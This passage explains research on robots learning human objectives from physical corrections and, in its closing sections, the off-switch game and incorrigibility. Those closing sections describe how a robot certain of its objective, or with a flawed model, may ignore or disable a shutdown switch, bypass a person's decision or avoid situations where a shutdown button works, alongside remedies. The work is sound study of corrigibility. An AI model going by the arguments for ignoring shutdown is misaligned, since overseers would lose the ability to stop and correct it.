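To measure how much the approximations hurt performance, Losey and colleagues simulated a point moving in a plane, with a person who wanted the coffee near the table. They compared the fast method with a QMDP that kept a full belief over two values of θ. When the simulated person followed the observation model, normalised regret was 0.55 for the full QMDP and 0.62 for the fast method. In another version, the person guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far from their preferred path. Both learning robots again had much lower regret than impedance control, and the full QMDP needed one fewer correction than the fast method.

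This result is encouraging for the single estimate and the use of paths, but it doesn't measure how much QMDP itself loses, because both robots used it. The researchers also set α so that the first update matched the change in the QMDP's belief, a reference that a designer with a real arm doesn't have.

Instead of learning weights, the robot could just adopt the bent path ξ_h as its new plan. In a simulation where the person wanted the coffee kept away from a laptop, a robot that did this needed more corrections than one that learned weights, because each push fixed only part of the path. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. Learned weights also apply in places where the person hasn't pushed the robot, so a robot that learns to stay low over one table will stay low over the next.

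In a third simulation, the robot had to learn two weights. When the simulated person corrected it perfectly, it made no difference whether the robot updated one weight at a time or all of them. When the person's corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards their body, they had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps if it updated all the weights and 3.56 if it updated one at a time. Much of the extra correcting was to undo what the robot had learned by accident.

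### Tests with people

In the first user study, ten people used a seven-joint arm that either learned from their pushes or used ordinary impedance control. The arm carried a cup on a 15-second trip with the wrong objective, and participants had to get it to keep the cup upright, carry it lower, or avoid a laptop. They did each task twice with each version of the arm.

People used less force with the learning robot than with impedance control (F(1,116) = 86.29), spent less time pushing (F = 75.52) and got a motion closer to the one the researchers had shown them (F = 21.85). F compares the difference between the two robots with the leftover variation between trials, and p is below 0.0001 for all three measures. The 116 degrees of freedom come from counting 120 trials by only ten people, which probably overstates the certainty of the results. But the effects are large, and the participants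 noticed them. On a seven-point scale where higher is better, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for how little effort it took and 4.8 as a collaborator, compared with 1.25 and 1.8 for impedance control.

Participants did not find the robot more predictable when it learned. They rated how easy it was to anticipate its response at 4.7 with learning and 4.9 without (p = 0.82). One participant told Bajcsy and colleagues that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. This is roughly what replanning should produce, because a weight can rise for some time before a different path becomes best.

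The second study, with 12 people, compared updating all the weights with updating one at a time. In one task only the weight on height was wrong. In the other, the robot also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which method the robot was using but didn't tell them how to push.

When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time gave final weights that were closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time protected the cup's angle better but did worse on the height (p < 0.001). A likely reason is that whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot adjusted the weight on angle and learned nothing about height. People thought this version interpreted their corrections better and needed less undoing. However, there was no significant difference in how hard or how long they pushed, and no overall difference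 in how good the resulting motion was.

So the case for updating one weight at a time rests mostly on the final weights, which matter if the robot keeps them for the next trip. Designers should also be careful about extending these results to richer tasks, because the robots had two or three features, all easy to see, and nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds.

### What else a correction can tell the robot

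The update treats each push as a separate event and uses only the change the push makes to the path. Researchers have since tried to recover some of the information this leaves out.

Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, dropped the assumption that pushes are independent. In one example, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that considers only the first push would wrongly infer that the person doesn't mind deforming the bag.

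Their method scores the whole sequence of pushes for each candidate θ. It adds up the reward of the path after every push, weighting earlier paths differently from later ones, and subtracts the person's total effort. It compares the result with the best score that any sequence of the same length could have reached under that θ. The robot computes these best scores beforehand so that it can learn during the task. With nine participants and three possible objectives, the method identified the right objective 82% of the time. Treating pushes as independent gave 31%, no better than guessing, and using only the final path gave 53%.

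The timing of a push is also informative. If the mug's owner lets the arm move for ten seconds before taking hold of it, they presumably found those ten seconds acceptable. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied this with 120 people who supervised an arm putting shapes into coloured holes. For each possible target, a model predicted when a person would step in, given how the arm had moved so far. Bayes' rule then turned the actual time into evidence about the target.

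At the start of a correction, the robot knew only where the person had taken hold of the gripper and which way they were moving it. Combining this information with the timing of the correction gave better estimates of the target than using either alone, as long as the data left out corrections in the last tenth of the motion. With those included, timing made the estimates worse. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the target.

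Wang and colleagues also compared their model, which used seven features of the motion, with one that assumed people step in when the path becomes inefficient. The seven-feature model predicted corrections better. People seem to react not only to how much reward they are losing but also to things like whether the arm is heading the right way, which the observation models above don't allow for.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the same experiment to learn a value for each moment of the robot's motion. Their method turns each correction into two kinds of comparison: the corrected motion should have a higher value than the motion it replaced, and the value should fall from one moment to the next until the person intervenes.

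Comparisons with the replaced motion were best for working out the target, and comparisons from before the push were best for predicting when a correction would come. A model that used both did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data.

Another result from Wang and Fitzgerald is more relevant to the update rule. Their method's error in locating the target was 0.07 (KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match) when it compared the two motions moment by moment, and 0.70 when it compared them only as wholes, though the second figure varied a lot between runs. The rule θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) also compares totals over whole paths, so it may be discarding useful detail. This evidence is indirect, since Wang and Fitzgerald were inferring a location rather than feature weights, and nobody has yet used the learned values to control an arm.

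### Keeping the uncertainty in the plan

Better readings of a push improve the estimate of θ, but the robot still plans as if its uncertainty were about to vanish. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) showed that a computer can account for this uncertainty when it plans, even in a very large problem. Its assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant earns 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

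They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. It mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training almost every block it placed was wrong. The best of several versions built 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict the probability that each block belongs in each position, and what the person will do next. A search program uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action. Compared with QMDP and a single estimate, this method represents many possible goals and accounts for the person's future actions.

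With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the person's actions fell from 200 to 158. In a study, real players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. Once, when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

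An arm holding a mug needs continuous torques many times a second, and a wrong movement can spill the coffee, whereas a player can remove a wrong block in one action. Speed may not be the main obstacle, though. The trained network did just as well when it chose actions without the search, so most of the computation can happen before the task begins.

The harder requirement is probably a good model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players trained only to maximise reward predicted real players' actions badly, including one designed to make the noisy choices that the observation model for pushes assumes. Models that imitated recorded players predicted them far better, and the best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation and planning. Building such a model for an arm would require recording how people push when they want something changed.

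### When one step really is enough

Some problems don't require planning with lasting uncertainty, because QMDP's assumption is true for them. These include the games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable, in which every goal has its own signal that can be given without losing task reward.

They also give a procedure for checking whether a game belongs to this class. The first step is to assume a person who acts as if working alone, and to compute how a robot that expects such a person would respond to each action, with a little randomness. The next step is to find the person's best action for each goal, given those responses. The game qualifies if no two goals share a best action and every best action still leaves the full reward within reach. The computation grows with the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. Ten goals, five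 pushes and five torques give 250 combinations, compared with 49 million choices per step in the general method.

In their block-building game, one shape needs both remaining blocks at the side and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Say the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.1, and each block scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The procedure then gives these values:

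| Person's block | Value if both belong at the side | Value if one belongs on top |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the second shape does slightly better by placing their block on top, because the imagined robot is then more likely to respond correctly. Each shape therefore has its own best action.

But the gap between 1.56 and 1.76 is small. A perfectly rational person always picks the action with the larger value. If people instead choose with probabilities proportional to the exponential of these values, as in the observation model for pushes, someone who wants the second shape still places their block at the side 45% of the time. Seeing a block at the side should raise the robot's probability for the first shape only from 0.10 to 0.14. So the exact result holds only if people are very consistent or have agreed with the robot on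 what each action means.

The mug task falls just outside the class because pushing takes effort. Suppose the owner could push before the first step, and the robot treated a push as "low" and no push as "high". If the two are equally likely, the average reward would be 1.125, compared with 1.25 for a robot that knows θ and 0.625 for one that has to wait for a push after the first step. The owner could avoid the loss of 0.125 by handing the mug to the arm, if doing so is equally easy at table height and at shoulder height. The robot could then infer how to carry the mug from the height of the handover, as long as both sides understand the signal that way.

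## Recognising a robot that is too sure of its objective

A robot can treat θ as hidden and pushes as evidence, and still behave as if it had been given the wrong θ. The user always sees much the same thing, an arm that doesn't respond to correction, but the causes and remedies differ. The easiest way to tell the causes apart is to record the robot's belief or weights after every push and compare them with what the person was trying to do.

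### A belief of zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each θ, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the person does.

A robot can learn an objective that it initially considers very unlikely, but not one to which it gives zero probability. In the earlier example, a downward push was eight times as likely from someone who wants the mug low (θ = +1) as from someone who wants it high. If the robot initially gives θ = +1 a probability of one in a thousand, four pushes raise that probability to 0.80. If it starts at one in a million, it needs seven pushes to pass one half. If it starts at zero, no number of pushes will change the probability, and the mug will stay low only while the owner holds it there.

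*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer θ from a person's orders. It notes that the mean of the robot's belief about θ eventually converges to the true value if the prior gives that value a nonzero probability.

A designer can unintentionally give the true objective a prior probability of zero by leaving it off a short list of candidates. In one set of experiments with a robot arm, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, by Bobu and colleagues, limited each of three weights to 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 19 different objectives after rescaling. These values suited the tasks, but if one of a user's true weights had been negative, that user's objective would have had a probability of zero from the start.

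Rounding can also produce a probability of exactly zero, because ordinary computer arithmetic turns numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴ into zero. In the earlier example, the absence of a push multiplied the odds of θ = +1 by 2/9. A robot that applied this factor 60 times a second would reach zero in about eight seconds. Storing logarithms of the probabilities avoids the zero, but the owner would then need some 360 pushes to undo those eight seconds. The underlying mistake is to count every sixtieth of a second without a push as separate evidence.

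If α is zero in the fast update rule for θ̂, no push can change the weights, just as if the robot had assigned zero probability to every other θ.

If a robot is too sure of its objective, its estimate of θ stays flat over time, even when people push it. A robot with the right θ also keeps a flat estimate when somebody bumps into it, so a flat estimate alone doesn't prove a fault. It indicates a fault when the pushes keep pointing the same way.

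### A preference the robot can't represent

Suppose the mug's owner wants the robot to carry it at chest height, but the robot's objective has a single weight that multiplies the mug's height. A positive weight makes the highest path best, and a negative weight makes the lowest path best. No weight makes chest height the best choice. This is misspecification, meaning that no objective the robot can represent matches what the person wants.

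The owner pushes the arm down from its high path until the weight changes sign and the arm dives towards the table. Then they pull it up again. The recorded weight swings back and forth and never settles. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that always does what is best for its estimate of θ can't follow an order that isn't best under any θ it can represent.

Keeping a full belief instead of one estimate doesn't solve this, because Bayes' rule only compares the available objectives with each other. Suppose the person is turning a mug upright, but the robot only considers objectives about the mug's height. Turning the mug also lowers it slightly, so each push has a probability of 0.02 if the person wants the mug low and 0.01 if they want it high. After five pushes the odds are 32 to 1. The robot is now 97% sure that the person wants the mug low, even though that objective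 is wrong and gave each push a probability of only 0.02.

Bobu and colleagues use these low probabilities to detect the problem. Their 2020 paper extends a 2018 conference paper, which dealt only with corrections, and builds on earlier work about how far a robot should trust its predictions of where pedestrians will walk. In the observation model, a number β sets how closely people's actions are assumed to follow the reward. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it along with θ and call it situational confidence. The robot infers a high β for a θ that explains the person's actions well, so if no θ does, β is low for all of them.

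A low β also limits the damage, because at β = 0 every push is equally likely under every θ and the belief about θ stays where it was. (The robot has to keep the overall size of θ fixed while it does this, since doubling θ and halving β gives the same predictions.)

The first test used demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole motion. Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were keeping the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right θ. When they were keeping it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot's belief spread out over all 19 objectives at the lowest values of β.

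Two further tests went less well. In one, which used a different starting position, some people who were avoiding their own bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The other test involved a feature the robot did have, closeness to the table. Under the robot's formula, the best way to stay close is to lower the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore left the robot unsure what they wanted, although all 12 together pointed to the right answer.

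### Discounting a push

Inferring β and θ together is too slow while someone is pushing, so Bobu and colleagues found a shortcut. They assume that a person first decides how the features should change and then looks for the easiest push that achieves it. The robot computes that easiest push, u*, and compares it with the actual one:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of joint torques, seven for their arm, and λ is the weight on effort. If someone pushes straight down and the mug goes down, hardly any effort is wasted and β̂ is high. If they push mostly sideways and the mug drops a little, they could have lowered it with much less effort, so they probably weren't trying to lower it. With λ = 1 and made-up units, a push with a squared size of 10 gives β̂ = 3.5 if the easiest push that lowers the mug by the same amount has a squared size of 9, and β̂ = 0.44 if it has a squared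 size of 2.

Another 12 people took part in an experiment to find out which values of β̂ count as low. Each person corrected one specified feature at a time. β̂ was significantly higher when it was computed with that feature in the robot's list than with it left out (p = 0.0017). The robot can use these data to work out how likely it is that its features explain a new push.

The update rule becomes

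θ̂ ← θ̂ + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

This is the earlier rule with an extra factor w between 0 and 1, the probability that the robot's features explain the push. If the intended path is 0.4 closer to the table and α is 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.36 when w is 0.9 and by only 0.04 when w is 0.1. The older method is the special case w = 1. (The value of w depends on the new θ̂ as well as on β̂, so the robot has to solve for both numerically.)

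A third group of 12 people tested the two rules on the arm. The arm carried the cup too high in half of the tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other half. The robot had the relevant feature in one version of each fault and lacked it in the other. The researchers again chose the objective and showed people the motion to aim for.

When the feature was missing, the new rule gave significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and the weights changed less (p = 0.0025). Regret was the difference between the features of the motion people wanted and those of the motion they got. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly, so the new rule didn't noticeably slow ordinary learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). They didn't report that the robot completed the task better or understood them better, which makes sense, because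 discounting a push meant to change tilt stops the robot from learning something false about height but teaches it nothing about tilt.

The calibration is hard to reproduce outside a laboratory. The researchers could label each push because they had told people what to correct, and they created missing features by hiding known ones. A manufacturer would want examples of pushes about features that nobody has thought of. Bobu and colleagues also point out that a low β̂ can result from either a missing feature or a wrong model of how people push. A long list of features makes a missing one harder to detect, because at least one listed feature will probably fit any single push. Only many varied pushes can show that no listed feature fits them all.

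### What to do with an unexplained push

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot assisting someone at close quarters may dismiss pushes it can't explain and carry on with its task. This protects the weights, but the user then has to hold the cup upright for the whole trip, just as they would with a belief of zero.

Milli and colleagues recommend obedience instead. In their simulations, a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and one with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more. They also found a test for missing features. A robot that uses the θ under which the person's orders are most probable, ignoring any prior, should nearly always follow the first order it gets. If it would disobey that order, its features are probably incomplete, and it should obey. For the arm, obedience could mean following the bent path ξ_h for the rest of the trip without drawing any conclusion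 about θ. The cup would stay roughly where the person put it, and the correction would not distort the learned weights.

Bobu and colleagues also suggest that the robot could ask for help in tasks it shares with a person. Later work has tried to supply the missing feature. Two papers on this, *Feature expansive reward learning* and *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features*, are cited in the 2026 studies of corrections by Ngui and colleagues and by Wang and Fitzgerald. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which Bobu co-wrote, the robot works out which features earlier demonstrations neglected, explains them, and asks for more demonstrations. But it chooses from features it already has, so it can ask how much a person cares about tilt only if somebody has given it tilt as a feature.

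### Taking people too literally

A robot can have the right features and a reasonable prior and still be impossible to correct in time. This happened in the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac when the person wanted both remaining blocks at the side and the robot assumed the person was acting as if alone. One move by the person could raise the robot's belief b in the right shape to at most 2b / (1 + b), so when b was below 1/3, no single move could save the build.

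Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It already assumes a perfectly careful person, so more faith in the person's care can't raise it. In general, if k actions are equally good for the true goal, m are equally good for the alternative, and the observed action is good for both, the ceiling is

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

With k = 1 and m = 5, the critical belief falls from 1/3 to 1/6, because the alternative goal now makes the observed action less likely. If the same actions are best for both goals, the robot learns nothing.

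In the record, this fault appears as a belief that moves in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose the pair build the same shape several times, and the robot carries its belief over from one build to the next. Starting from b = 0.1, each block at the side doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9, 8:9 and 16:9. The robot gets the first three builds wrong and the fourth right, although the person did the same thing every time. The robot needs a different assumption about why the person chose that action, such as that they were trying to teach it. More features or a smaller α would not help.

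### The off-switch game

Sometimes a person wants to stop the robot. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed when a robot that serves a person's objective has a reason to let that person switch it off. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the person, who knows U. It can act at once, bypassing the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. For the arm, the action might be swinging the mug over a laptop, and the switch could be a hand that blocks the way.

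Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when it is worth +1 and stops it when it is worth −1, so waiting earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average, which is 0.4 more than acting at once.

| Probability that the action is worth +1 | Acting at once | Letting a rational person decide | Gain from deferring |
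|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. The gain comes entirely from information, because the robot learns from the person's choice whether U is positive. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting and could only lose the 0.2. A robot that is certain of U also expects to learn nothing from the person, so it expects no gain from waiting.

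"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that the switch is the only source of information about U in its game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

### What if the person makes mistakes?

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, so even the smallest chance of human error gives it a reason to ignore the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief about U and any rate of error. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting earns 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, which is better than acting at once if e is below 0.4. More generally, a robot that gives the action a probability p of being good should defer only if e is smaller than both p and 1 − p, which means the person must be less likely to make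 a mistake than the robot would be on its own. At p = 0.99, an error rate of 2% is enough for the robot to act without waiting.

Sometimes we want a robot that doesn't defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Milli and colleagues prove that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that infers θ and acts on it can do better than one that always obeys. But their proof assumes that the robot's model is right, and because of what happens when the model is missing features, they conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

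Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulation that the person gets the most value when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence. A more uncertain robot defers more readily but is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### What if the robot's model is wrong?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot is properly uncertain about θ and still ignores the person. One action is worth 1. Another is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program and computes 2 + 52θ instead. For that robot the second action looks better than the first under both values of θ, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. It also ignores a shutdown button if there is one. The result is −50 in 5% of games, which lowers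 the average by 2.5. The other games can't make up for this because none of them is worth more than 2.

The theorem about deferring doesn't apply here, because it requires the robot's belief about the reward to be correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. Carey replies that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which nobody can compute. That seems right, and the arm that is pushed towards chest height is a small example. However unsure the robot is about how much weight to give height, the correct reward isn't among those it considers.

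Carey's partial remedy is to hard-code the robot to shut down on command instead of letting it decide. In his example, the person then gets an average of 0.9. The protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down, so that it has no preference either way, doesn't reliably prevent this, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button brings the problem back.

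### What if the robot is certain and right?

If the robot is certain and correct, deferring to a fallible person only loses reward. Suppose a good action earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and not acting earns 0. The person misjudges 5% of actions, and the robot is 99% sure that its action is good. If the robot's estimate is accurate, acting earns 0.98 on average and deferring earns 0.94, so deferring loses 0.04. If the true probability is only 0.6, acting earns 0.2 and deferring earns 0.55, so acting loses 0.35. The robot should therefore defer if the true probability is 0.6 in more than about one in ten of the cases where it is 99% sure.

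Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knows the person's objective exactly may not know all the facts. For example, the owner may have noticed a crack in the mug that the robot missed.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, strengthened the reply. In their version, the person sends the robot a set of preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes they like better, and the robot uses them to estimate the person's utility. It then decides whether to try a new recipe, do nothing or ask. If people make errors, asking is never the best choice for a robot without uncertainty, but it can be for a robot with uncertainty, depending on the size of the errors. Benavoli and colleagues point out that this depends only on whether the robot is certain, not on whether it is right. A robot that is certain therefore ignores people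 just as readily when it is wrong.

They ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy preferences and estimated the person's utility in one of four ways. The robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred to the person. The three that kept some measure of uncertainty did, and they differed little from one another, so even a rough measure was much better than none. The fast method that Losey and colleagues use for the arm also keeps a single estimate, θ̂, so although their robot learns from pushes, it has no reason to wait for one.

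Asking may also carry a penalty. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot that is certain of its objective then never asks, even if the person is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. If the penalty is 0.1, a robot that is 95% sure won't ask even a rational person, since it would gain only 0.05. Their model also assumes that both sides know the robot's prior, and they leave open how to choose a prior that favours deferring. The model therefore doesn't answer Carey's objection.

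Uncertainty also doesn't always lead to deference when the robot knows things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. An arm that has sensed a child reaching under a hot mug might reasonably keep moving when the owner, who can't see the child, tries to stop it. Letting the robot and the person exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should. These include that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

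A later paper by Benavoli and colleagues, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), suggests two changes. The first is to let people say that they can't compare two options. If they have to choose anyway, they may answer differently on different days. The robot would treat this inconsistency as error and have less reason to defer. The second is to give shutdown instructions strict priority over the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them. The arm would then stop when its owner says stop, however sure it is of θ.
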